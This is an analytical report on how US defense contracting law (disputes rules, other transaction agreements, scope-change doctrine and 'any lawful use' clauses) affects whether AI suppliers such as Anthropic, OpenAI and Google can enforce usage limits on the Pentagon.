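The Contract Disputes Act governs disputes over FAR contracts. A supplier that believes an agency has broken the contract submits a claim to the contracting officer, who works for the agency. The officer's decision is final unless the supplier appeals in time. While a dispute is pending, the standard disputes clause requires the contractor to "proceed diligently" with the work. Trope points out in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that commercial contracts seldom include such a duty. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) defends it, arguing that the military needs the contractor's support for its mission during a dispute.

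If an agency breached its contract by using a model to rank targets, the supplier would normally have to file a claim and keep the model running. Tillipman expects a decision months or years after the contested use. The remedy is usually money, and the amount might be small because the agency has paid for the service and the supplier would struggle to prove what it lost from the prohibited use.

A supplier's lawyer might argue that the duty to keep working doesn't cover a claim about forbidden use. The basic disputes clause applies that duty to claims "arising under the contract", which, according to Defense Acquisition Magazine, are claims that another clause, such as the one on changes, could resolve. If no other clause offers a remedy for forbidden use, a claim about it may fall outside that definition. An alternate version of the disputes clause extends the duty to claims that merely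 relate to the contract, so an assessor should check which version the contract contains.

Trope applies these rules to Google's work on Project Maven. Google's contract is not public, but if the defense procurement rules covered it, stopping work in 2018 would probably have breached it, and the breach would have gone into the performance records that agencies consult before awarding new contracts. Google could safely decline to seek more work once the contract ended, and it did. The government, by contrast, can end a FAR contract at its own convenience.

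DAU's *Contracting Cone*, a guide from the Pentagon's acquisition university, describes OTs as legally binding instruments other than standard procurement contracts. The Contract Disputes Act covers procurement contracts, so it does not apply to OTs, and the parties have to write their own rules for disagreements. The Department of Defense suggests steps such as escalating to senior officials, setting response deadlines and using alternatives to litigation.

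Under an OT, neither the act nor its standard clause obliges a supplier to keep a model running, so the supplier could negotiate a right to suspend service as soon as it finds a forbidden use. But the Pentagon could insist on adding the FAR's duty to keep performing during a dispute. If the OT has no dispute terms, the supplier would have to argue in court over whether it may stop.

### When an integrator stands in between

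An integrator signs two contracts, one to license the developer's model and another to sell a finished system to the military. Neither contract includes both the developer and the military. The developer's limit binds the military only if the integrator accepts it and then gets the military to make the same promise. Federal contracting is better suited to passing obligations the other way, from the government down to subcontractors.

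In early 2026 the Pentagon had access to Claude both through Anthropic's own agreement and inside Palantir's Maven Smart System. Suppose an officer wanted to use Claude in a weapon that selects and strikes targets without human oversight. Anthropic's Pentagon policy had always forbidden lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's own agreement was a two-year OT worth up to $200 million, under which the company would help the Pentagon identify uses and eventually design a prototype. Anthropic says fully autonomous weapons were never among the use cases in its Pentagon contracts. But leaving a use off a list is weaker than banning it, because the parties can add to the list. If the OT contains the ban, the Pentagon made that promise directly to Anthropic, which could object under whatever dispute process the OT provides, but only if the officer was working under that agreement.

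The officer was more likely to be using Maven. According to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, Claude was proposing targets in Maven for the Iran campaign. The US District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that the Pentagon's platform partners had agreed to Anthropic's special usage policy. Palantir had made its promise to Anthropic, and the Pentagon had made its promises to Palantir. If Palantir's government contract did not repeat the ban, the officer would not break any contract, and Anthropic could complain only to Palantir about its customer's conduct.

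If the contract did repeat the ban, Palantir could bring a claim against the Pentagon, but it would have little reason to sue a major customer on another company's behalf. Anthropic could not bring the claim itself, because the Contract Disputes Act reserves such claims for the company that holds the government contract. The court described the policy as "a purely contractual limit", so Anthropic had only these promises to rely on.

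Some evidence suggests that the limits still mattered to the Pentagon. Anthropic says in its complaint that the department had earlier agreed to the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Late in 2025 the department asked Anthropic to give up its usage policy for every current and future deployment, which would include those through partners. The department would have had less reason to ask if Palantir's contract had left it entirely free, though it may also have wanted to keep Anthropic from pressuring Palantir.

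An integrator can also change models while keeping its own contract. In October 2026, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Sankar has an interest in presenting the switch as painless. Even so, a developer whose model reaches the military through an integrator risks being replaced if it objects, while the military keeps the rest of the system.

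### Getting hold of the text

Announcements often leave the governing contract unclear. As Tillipman noted, when OpenAI announced its classified-network deal in February 2026, the company called it an "agreement," a "contract" and a "deal" without naming the type. Biddle's records include an amended contract document from the day of the deal that provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside military units, so the classified work appears to run under an amended version of the July 2025 OT. The government completely blacked out the document's "System Oversight" section.

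Even a document the government releases may not be the one in force. The Intercept (2026) published a page showing that the Pentagon wanted a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the page came from a draft, that it had rejected the language, and that the signed agreement omits it. The Intercept had requested only final, signed documents, and none of the papers it received were labeled as drafts. An assessor who finds a promising clause should check for signatures and for later modifications that replace it.

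OTs can be especially hard to obtain. Federal law exempts proposals, business plans and some technical information that companies submit for them from public-records requests for five years. Those documents may contain the limits a supplier proposed.

### Tillipman's case against the public debate

Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that the Pentagon's other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department, according to an undisputed account in the court order. Tillipman thinks people on both sides of the dispute wrongly treated a supplier's power to restrict the government as new. In the Washington Technology article, Tillipman argues that contractors restrict government use of their products all the time, and that how far they can go depends on the purchase route, the contract type and the terms they negotiate.

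Anthropic's history with the Pentagon supports this. The military used Claude with both bans in place for about a year before the dispute became public, and a defense agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance while the bans applied. The Pentagon could stop buying from a supplier whose terms it disliked, but Anthropic's terms were not improper.

Tillipman sees a larger failure in that commercial purchases leave the government without adequate transparency, audit rights, data protections or safeguards against dependence on one vendor. Relatedly, according to Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, Part 12 is poorly suited to making a supplier disclose training data, model weights or audit logs because it treats the government as just another customer.

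This criticism fits commercial purchases better than OTs, where the Pentagon can negotiate for any audit right it wants. The July 2025 agreements required all four companies to brief officials on their models and forecast the risks of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Biddle that trusting companies to report such risks is a conflict of interest. A briefing is weaker than an audit because the company chooses what to show.

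Better audit rights for the government would not help a supplier enforce its limits. They would let officials inspect the model and its maker, but the supplier needs to know how officials use the model. Anthropic could not see that directly, whichever contract applied.

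## Judging how far a contract's scope can grow

A contract can exclude targeting without mentioning it. If an army buys a model only to translate captured documents, ranking targets is outside the contract's scope, and someone has to change the contract before the supplier must support that use. This protection lasts only while the scope stays narrow, but the parties can widen it after signing, and the original wording often leaves them room to do so.

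### The ways a contract grows

The purpose clause usually leaves the most room for new uses. If the stated purpose is to "translate captured documents for the intelligence staff", an officer who wants a ranked target list needs a signed change to the contract. A contract to "support military decision-making" already covers that list, so the system's use may change completely without any change to the text.

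The parties can also sign modifications that add deliverables (the things the supplier has to hand over), extend the end date or open a new network to the product. Modifications normally need the supplier's agreement, so the supplier can refuse, as Anthropic did in early 2026 over classified networks. They can also undo an exclusion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Pentagon had affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would not use the company's services under its contract. Serving them would take "a follow-on modification", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the OpenAI deal. The exclusion therefore lasts only until OpenAI and the Pentagon sign a modification, which the public may never see.

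Raising a contract's ceiling does not by itself spend money or permit new uses, but it removes a point at which the purchase might stop. Once orders reach the ceiling, officials have to justify a larger one or start a new purchase, and somebody may then ask what the money has bought so far. If officials raise the ceiling years early, orders can continue without anyone having to ask this.

Under an umbrella contract, the government agrees general terms once and then places task orders, each with its own users, quantities and funding. In July 2025 the US Army combined 75 Palantir contracts and subcontracts into a single agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025). An assessor needs to read both the umbrella contract for the general terms and the task orders for the uses.

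Section 4022 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, lets the Pentagon follow a prototype OT with a production award to the same company without a new competition. The Pentagon must have used competitive procedures to choose the participants, and it must determine that they completed the prototype successfully. Wording that Congress added in 2022 allows the production award even if the original request for proposals did not mention production. In December 2024 Congress defined a follow-on as an award that implements a prototype's results "for continued or expanded use". A company that won a competition to build a trial version for one headquarters can therefore end up supplying the whole department.

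Some checks apply to large awards. If the Pentagon expects a follow-on to cost more than $100 million, a senior official must find in writing that it is essential to "critical national security objectives" and notify the congressional defense committees when using the authority. For a prototype expected to cost more than $500 million, Congress gets at least 30 days' advance notice. The follow-on may be an ordinary procurement contract or another OT. Either way it is a new agreement, so a limit on use that the supplier negotiated in the prototype agreement lapses unless the parties write it in again.

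### The legal test for a change that goes too far

US law limits how far a contract can grow. The Competition in Contracting Act requires agencies to buy through full and open competition, which an agency could evade by awarding a small contract and then modifying it into a large one. Courts and protest boards therefore ask whether the modified contract is still the one that companies competed for.

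The leading case is the Federal Circuit's *AT&T Communications, Inc. v. Wiltel, Inc.* (1993). In 1986 the General Services Administration asked for bids on FTS2000, a ten-year contract for "a comprehensive set of telecommunications services" across the federal government, and AT&T won the larger share. In March 1992 AT&T proposed adding T3 circuits, which carried data 28 times faster than any circuit of their type in the contract. The agency signed a modification that same month, worth about $100 million. Two rivals, WilTel and MCI, protested that the agency should have held a new competition, and a board agreed with them. The Federal Circuit reversed the board's decision.

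The board had compared the new circuits with the old ones, but the court compared the whole contract before and after the change and found that AT&T was still providing comprehensive telecommunications services. It then asked what the original bidders would reasonably have expected. They knew that the contract would run for ten years and should keep pace with commercial technology. They had read a clause inviting improvements "for any other purpose which presents a service advantage to the Government", so a faster circuit would not have surprised them. The court stated the general rule that "a broad original competition may validate a broader range of later modifications".

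A narrower contract led to a different result five years earlier. In *B-229972* (1988), GAO, the congressional audit office that also hears bid protests, considered a challenge by Avtron, a losing bidder, to changes in a contract for a stand that tests aircraft generators. GAO found that the modified contract would differ materially from the one the companies had competed for, and that the work needed a new competition. When a contract covers one machine built to a specification, a rival can compare changes against that specification, so a drafter who wants room to expand the work will write something broader, closer to FTS2000.

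Lawyers often call all of this the cardinal-change doctrine, though the name belongs first to a related rule that protects the contractor. Under that rule, the government breaches the contract if it makes a change so drastic that the contractor must perform "duties materially different from those originally bargained for". The competitor's version protects companies that might have bid for the changed work. Spriggs Law Group's *What is cardinal change and what to do* (2023) explains that the question in both is whether the modified contract calls for essentially the same performance. Neither rule gives a claim to a civil liberties group, a soldier, or a person whose phone records end up in a model.

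The test is also poorly suited to general-purpose AI. It depends on what the supplier has to do, and a company that hosts a language model does the same thing whether users ask about fuel depots or apartment blocks. If the Pentagon moved a model from writing memos to compiling target lists without asking for a new product, a court that followed *Wiltel* might well find that the performance had not changed. The test also comes from a statute on procurement contracts, so it is doubtful that it applies to OTs.

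The companies that can protest do so to win work. Palantir challenged the Defense Intelligence Agency in 2026 because it wanted to bid on a data-analysis system. It argued that the agency was breaking the law by refusing to consider a commercial product, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A rival with that motive might happen to stop a contract from spreading into surveillance, but it would then presumably offer to do the surveillance itself. A rival that holds a similar agreement has little reason to complain.

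### The four agreements of July 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. OpenAI's had started in June. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) said the companies would develop AI agents "across a variety of mission areas". Its head at the time, Doug Matty, listed warfighting, intelligence, business and enterprise information systems, which together cover most of what a military does.

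The contracts were not public until The Intercept sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The government released more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Biddle found that the companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Translating intercepts, ranking targets and steering a drone, three of the four sample uses from the policy comparison, all fit that wording. The fourth, profiling American residents, also fits if an official can connect the profiles to a military decision. Any limit on that use has to come from another clause or from law.

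All four agreements also referred to refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI and war, told Biddle that this casts doubt on the red lines some of the companies later announced on autonomous weapons. The criticism has some force, but the term "autonomous systems" covers cargo drones and network defense tools as well as weapons, and a company could work on the first two and still refuse to let its model choose whom to strike.

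Finding further uses was part of the work under these agreements, so anyone who signed one should have expected its uses to expand. The Pentagon could give the companies briefings on "operational missions and threats" and test data for military tasks. The companies would advise on the Pentagon's AI strategy and join it in tabletop exercises, in which people play through simulated crises.

Later modifications to the contract listed additional deliverables, whose descriptions the government blacked out on grounds of military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. OpenAI and the government signed modification P00003 on February 6, 2026. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) described one deliverable from the text released under that number as testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets", without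 specifying the problems. The released text also contained the disputed wording on refusals, which OpenAI says it rejected before signing.

That dispute shows how hard it can be to establish what a modified contract contains. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that the released text was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation. Some days later, the lawyer said the text was not final and the correct one would follow, but gave no date. The signed text may be ordinary, but for a time the government's own lawyer could not say which text was in force.

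On February 27, OpenAI and the Pentagon signed an update to their agreement that opened the military's classified networks to the company's models. The update kept the heading about mission models, but the government redacted everything beneath it. The Pentagon had already reached a similar deal with xAI by February 23, and Google had one by May 1. In less than a year, prototype deals had become the basis for using AI on the networks where the military plans operations.

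An outsider would not have seen the change in spending records. HigherGov, a site that compiles federal award data, lists OpenAI's agreement as competitively awarded, with about $2 million committed against the $200 million ceiling. Between the award and the end of March 2026, the end date moved from June 2026 to June 2027 and the potential value rose by one dollar, to $1,999,999. The record may be out of date, or the money for classified work may run through another account.

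A rival who challenged the move to classified networks would probably have lost under *Wiltel*, since any company that bid to build "warfighting" prototypes would have expected secret work eventually. The most likely challengers were also signing the same kind of deal. Congress learned no more about the terms than the public did. In July, Senator Warren's office asked for the full terms of the eight classified-network agreements, including changes that either side had proposed in negotiation. It also asked whether all eight were identical and whether OpenAI's terms had changed between February 28 and May 1. The senator wrote that earlier requests had brought no detail beyond the phrase "lawful operational use".

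### The Maven Smart System

Maven has a longer public record, in which money, users and functions grew at different speeds. Palantir became the project's main industry partner after Google left, and built a software platform around Maven's object detections under a prototype OT. In May 2024 the Army turned that prototype into a five-year production contract with a $480 million ceiling. The Army requested and received only one bid, as the statute allows.

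| Date | Contract | Users |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Production contract, ceiling $480 million | Thousands planned, at five combatant commands |
| September 2024 | Separate contract for $99.8 million | Access for all the military services |
| May 2025 | Ceiling raised by $795 million to $1.275 billion | More than 20,000 |
| January 2026 | No announced change | About 50,000 |
| September 2026 | Budget request for wider access pending | More than 100,000 |

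*Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported the plan for thousands of users at five commands. One was Transportation Command, so the intended users included logistics staff early on. The next contract came from a different Army office, the Army Research Laboratory, and extended the platform to every service, according to GovCon Wire's *Palantir Receives $100M Army Contract for Maven Smart System Expansion* (2024). An assessor who followed only the first contract would have missed this expansion.

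The Army then more than doubled the contract's ceiling. DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025) quoted an Army official who said the service had raised it "in anticipation of future demand" and had not yet decided what to buy. When asked which units would get the new licenses, the Army and the Pentagon referred questions to each other. The spending data partly support the Army. A HigherGov record last modified in September 2025 puts orders under the contract at about $329 million. That is about two-thirds of the original ceiling after sixteen months of a five-year term, so the contract was on course to run out early. But the Army raised the ceiling well before it had to, with a one-paragraph public announcement.

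That modification is numbered P00005, which implies four earlier ones, but none of them appears among the contract's public announcements. It is also unclear when the platform itself came under the contract. CSIS says fall 2025, but the federal award data describe a Maven Smart System contract from the beginning.

The number of users grew about fivefold between May 2025 and September 2026, faster than the contract's ceiling. The Pentagon is still expanding access to the platform, which James Mazol told a conference in September was going "to all the commands, to the National Guard Bureau", according to Harper. The Guard also works inside the United States, after floods or during unrest, where a platform that fuses surveillance feeds raises different questions than it does in the Gulf.

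The change in functions matters most for limits on use, but it is the least visible in the contract. In 2017 the software drew boxes around objects such as trucks. On the current platform, according to CSIS, a user can pick a detected target, compare the aircraft or weapons that could reach it by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. Central Command's version already drew on 179 data sources in 2024. In an Army exercise series in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using the platform matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had relied on more than 2,000 people.

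In November 2024, six months after the production contract began, Palantir announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring the language model Claude to classified networks. By early 2026 the model was proposing targets. The Pentagon's two announcements about the contract mention a prototype and software licenses, but not language models. The license arrangement helps explain how that could happen. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, points out that Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the Army. A license gives a number of people access to a product that its owner keeps improving. The owner can add a new function through a software update, and an official counting licenses would not see a change in what the Army bought.

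Toh worries that a military that rents its analysis software has less reason to learn how to build it or judge its risks. This dependence also makes the contract's scope harder to limit. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, an approved acquisition program with its own place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year. The 2027 budget request includes more than $1.5 billion to widen access to the platform. By the time a rival protested the next modification, the military would already have planned heavily around one supplier's product.

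Feinberg's office has since gone further with Palantir's other products. A one-page memo of August 4, 2026, titled "Funding Palantir", directed officials to find up to $243.9 million for the company's services through March 2027. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo* (2026) reports that the memo praised Palantir's help with delays in munitions production but named no products and no source for the money. Feinberg also asked for funding options through 2028. The memo is not a contract, and officials would still have to place orders, but they would have a supplier and a sum before they had a use.

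### Why buyers want the room

The Pentagon has a serious case for broad scope. When companies bidding for FTS2000 offered T3 circuits as an extra, the General Services Administration did not evaluate them, but by 1992 it had decided that federal agencies needed them. Language models change much faster than telephone circuits did. A contract signed in mid-2025 with a closed list of tasks would have left out abilities that models acquired within months, and adding each one would have required another negotiation. Army officials made a similar argument for Maven's ceiling, saying that units get their licenses sooner when the groundwork is in place. Getting licenses sooner can matter a good deal in a war.

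Prototypes also exist to find out what a technology is good for. The law counts a "pilot or novel application of commercial technologies" as a prototype project, and nobody can fix a novel use before piloting it. The Transportation Command specialists who built dozens of apps during the Iran war were doing what such agreements are supposed to encourage. Secrecy can also be defended, since a published list of deliverables would show an adversary where the Pentagon expects AI to help.

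These reasons justify leaving the list of permitted uses open, but not omitting the forbidden ones. A contract can ban a few named uses and allow everything else, which still leaves staff free to invent apps. OpenAI says its own agreement combines broad permission with red lines, so that company, at least, considers the combination workable. Secrecy is also a weak reason for keeping information from Congress, whose defense committees routinely handle classified programs. An official told DefenseScoop that memos like the one Palantir received were standard practice for many companies, but declined to name another company that had received one.

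### Warning signs in a contract file

Most of these signs can have an innocent explanation. They tell an assessor which document to ask for next.

- The purpose names a benefit to the buyer, such as "military utility", and no task. Try the four sample uses on it. If all of them fit, the purpose clause limits nothing.
- Lists end in open phrases. OpenAI's amended contract lets the company's engineers work in "warfighting support settings including, but not limited to," combatant commands, so the list of places does not confine them.
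- Modification numbers skip. A file that holds the original contract and P00005 is missing four documents, any of which could have changed the terms on use.
- A heading survives from one version to the next while the text under it disappears. Comparing the headings still shows which subjects the parties reopened.
- The end date moves and the money doesn't, which suggests that the work has changed or that another contract is paying for it.
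- Orders name a product but no task. HigherGov describes one uncompeted order for the Washington Navy Yard, placed under the Army's umbrella agreement with Palantir, as "Operational Level - Palantir Licenses".
- The file contains no reason for skipping competition. The Navy Yard order does give one, that only one company can provide the product. The "Funding Palantir" memo is silent on the justifications that the law requires, as Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, noted.
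- A prototype agreement provides for follow-on production but does not carry the supplier's limits forward. The supplier will have to win them again, from a buyer that by then knows how much it wants the product.
- Records vanish. The Pentagon confirmed that it had removed public records of roughly $200 million in AI surveillance contracts, including a $142 million Project Maven contract with the staffing company ECS Federal, according to Poulson, in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records*. An official cited national security exceptions in the procurement rules. Anyone tracking a contract over several years should save a copy of each record when it appears.

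## Reading "any lawful use" clauses and their exceptions

A contract with a broad purpose can still forbid particular uses, but an "any lawful use" clause makes that harder. The clause gives the government every use the law permits, so a supplier's ban holds only if another sentence in the contract preserves it. An assessor who finds the clause should check whether each exception beside it forbids anything that the law allows.

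### The January 2026 memo

The Department of War (2026) made the clause its policy in a six-page AI strategy memo from Hegseth dated January 9. Most of the memo is about speed. Hegseth wanted new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He told staff to treat slowness as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't reliably do what people intend.

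Hegseth addressed supplier limits near the end, in a paragraph where he also attacked ideological "tuning" of models. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

The contract language takes away a supplier's right to object, but training or a filter can still make the model refuse a request. Tillipman thinks the demand for unconstrained models can reasonably be read to rule out those technical safeguards too. On that reading, a supplier that signs the clause but keeps the safeguards has met only part of the demand in Hegseth's memo.

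The memo binds officials, not suppliers. Its order covers the department's contracts to procure AI services. Other transaction (OT) agreements are not procurement contracts, so a supplier with one could have argued that the order did not apply. The Pentagon still sought lawful-use wording from its suppliers that spring.

### The clause for civilian agencies

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause for AI contracts released in March, included similar wording for civilian agencies. It would have given the government an irrevocable license to use a supplier's system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The system could not have refused a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but the supplier would not have had to retrain the model. Suppliers would presumably have had to remove filters that enforce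 their own policies, but could have kept refusals the model learned in training.

GSA also drafted the clause to override any conflicting document. The clause was to count as part of the list of products and services, which ranks first in a commercial contract, so it would have overridden a ban in the supplier's license. The one way around this was for the agency and the supplier to agree to revise the license paragraph for an individual order, so a supplier with enough bargaining power could have restored its limits one order at a time.

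The draft met heavy opposition from industry and objections from advocacy groups. ARI expressed "grave concerns" in its *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) and singled out the irrevocable license, which GSA dropped in June. Under the redraft, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the government could use a model only for the purposes and scope of work defined in the contract or order. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower grant of rights.

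A final version of the clause became mandatory for new GSA contracts on October 19. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a change to its buying rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, notes that the clause overrides any conflicting supplier policy or terms of service. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reviews the changes since June and does not list a return of the broad license among them. A supplier's ban on some use should therefore still apply unless it conflicts with another term of the clause.

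The government can still pressure suppliers, because it can suspend a model at any time and test it for "unsolicited ideological content". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) that the final wording is better balanced but still leaves "a little bit of room" for an official to coerce a vendor.

GSA had published its drafts, taken comments twice and backed down. The Pentagon negotiated its own wording privately, with one company at a time.

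### What suppliers accepted in spring 2026

By May 1, eight companies had agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. Accounts differ slightly on the wording.

| Supplier | Date in 2026 | Permitted use, as published or reported | Limits, as published or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | February | Similar to "any lawful purpose" | Not public |
| OpenAI | February 27, amended by March 2 | "All lawful purposes" | Sentences on weapons, high-stakes decisions, surveillance and law enforcement |
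| Google | April 27 | "Any lawful government purpose" | No mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control" |
| Oracle | May 1 | "Lawful use" | Not public |
| Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Reflection | May 1 | "Lawful operational use" | Not public |

The Oracle wording comes from the company's announcement (Oracle, 2026), while the Department of War used "lawful operational use" for all eight. Lawyers might argue over whether "operational" excludes research, but none of these phrases bars the buyer from any lawful military use. Reflection had not publicly released any model when the Pentagon announced its agreement, as Senator Warren's office pointed out, so the permission was in place before outsiders had a model to examine.

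Google's terms are known only through leaks. According to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, a source in the company said the two sides had agreed that the AI "shouldn't" be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. If the contract uses "should", a government lawyer will argue that the sentence isn't binding. The phrase about oversight is also ambiguous, since it could apply to both uses or only to the weapons. If it applies to both, the terms would allow domestic mass surveillance with appropriate human oversight.

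The contract reportedly gives Google no veto, and Tom's Hardware reports that Google must help modify its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Turner, who later resigned from Google DeepMind, called the terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" in a post quoted by Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

Google did keep one kind of limit. A lawful-use clause covers what the military does with a product it has bought, but the supplier can still decline to build the next one. On the day Google signed, Bloomberg reported that the company had pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review.

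OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company. If the reports about Google are right, Google's later terms were looser. Only Anthropic refused lawful-use wording, and Fortune (2026) noted that Google could cite the legal and business risks of refusing when answering its own critics. Warren asked in July whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies narrower language than it offered Anthropic. The answer would show whether the dispute was about the limits or about Anthropic.

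### OpenAI's terms, phrase by phrase

OpenAI negotiated its classified-network agreement in a few days. According to Tillipman, Altman later conceded that the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter backing Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store. By March 2, OpenAI and the Pentagon had added language on surveillance to the agreement.

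OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes the key contract passages and three red lines. The red lines rule out using OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. They are unconditional, but most of the contract sentences meant to carry them out include conditions.

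The clause first permits the department to use the system for "all lawful purposes", provided each use fits applicable law, the department's "operational requirements" and "well-established" safety and oversight protocols. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026), an analysis published by the research lab Answer.AI, found that these conditions add almost no restriction. The condition about applicable law repeats "lawful", and the department decides what its operations require. The department would probably also write the protocols, since none are well established for this technology. If a command wanted a model to rank targets, a task nobody had tested it for, and drafted a one-page protocol that morning, OpenAI could argue that the protocol was not "well-established" but would have little other basis for objecting.

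Under the weapons sentence, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" in cases where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Suppose a commander sends a group of drones to hunt radar vehicles, choosing the area, the two-hour time limit and the type of target, and nobody approves the individual strikes. The relevant policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A government lawyer would argue that the commander used that judgment at launch and that no rule requires human control over each strike, so the ban does not apply. OpenAI's red line, read on its own, would forbid the same mission.

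Besides citing this sentence, OpenAI says that its models run only in the cloud, under safeguards it controls, and that autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. This engineering argument could be right even if the sentence restricts nothing.

The published terms treat other high-stakes decisions the same way. The system may not take over a decision that requires a human's approval "under the same authorities". If the Pentagon used a model to suspend the network access of employees the model scored as security risks, the contract would forbid this only if an existing rule required a person to sign off.

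On domestic law enforcement, the contract forbids what the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws forbid. That act restricts the use of federal troops as police, but a president can get around it by invoking the Insurrection Act. In the blog post *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, inrearkansas, a former CIA lawyer, adds that it is at least arguable that courts cannot review a president's finding that an insurrection exists. In a city under such an order, the exception would cancel the ban just when people were most worried about troops acting as police.

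The original surveillance terms barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". The March 2 addition opens with "consistent with applicable laws" and forbids the department to use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". Another sentence states the department's understanding that this rules out deliberate tracking, including through "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

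Suppose an Army intelligence unit has bought a dataset of phone locations and is looking for a foreign officer who recruits sources near an American port. An analyst asks the model which phones have repeatedly been in the same places as the officer's. The model lists forty, and most belong to people who live nearby.

The search has a foreign-intelligence purpose, and agencies have argued that they can buy such data without a warrant, so the department would call it lawful. The unit follows written procedures, so the monitoring is not "unconstrained". The analyst also wasn't trying to watch the residents, whose movements came up in a search for someone else. Lawyers call this incidental collection, and the word "intentionally" matters in such cases. Tillipman warns that it could make compliance depend on how officials describe a search, regardless of what the search turns up. In her July letter,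 Warren asked whether the eight agreements allow this kind of surveillance.

The analyst then picks one of the forty phones and looks up where it has been for the past six months, which is deliberate tracking with bought data. On an ordinary reading, the search breaks the March 2 terms if the phone belongs to a citizen or a green-card holder, but probably not if it belongs to a foreign student. According to inrearkansas, "U.S. persons and nationals" leaves out undocumented immigrants and people who are in the country legally but temporarily. If the analyst doesn't know whose phone it is, the two sides would have to argue about what "intentionally" requires someone to know.

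The agreement excludes agencies "like the NSA", which may or may not include an Army intelligence unit. The former CIA lawyer points out that defense intelligence components other than the NSA can handle information under Pentagon procedures that no court reviews, so an official who wanted less scrutiny would give the system to the Army.

Tillipman reads "consistent with applicable laws" as making the whole ban depend on legal authorities that the Pentagon interprets, rather than as an independent prohibition. The sentence on bought data weighs against that reading. If the ban covered only surveillance that is already illegal, naming purchases that agencies consider legal would add almost nothing, and courts try to avoid interpretations that leave words without effect. The sentence also states the department's own understanding, which its lawyers would find awkward to disown. This is the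 strongest limit in the published terms, and OpenAI got it after the public complained.

Tillipman suggests two ways to fix the remaining gap. The contract could define domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results, or it could require a specific procedure when such results appear. In the port case, the second option would send a list with forty residents on it to a reviewer before anyone could search further.

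### Does the contract freeze today's law?

Most of OpenAI's terms depend on laws and policies that the government can change. OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so its systems must stay within those rules even if the government later relaxes them. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law on the day of signing.

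Howard and Versweyveld think the published wording doesn't freeze the law. Lawyers who want to do that write a freezing clause, found mainly in international investment agreements, under which only the laws in force at signing govern the deal. Nobody would need such clauses if "applicable law" already had that meaning, and OpenAI's published text doesn't contain one.

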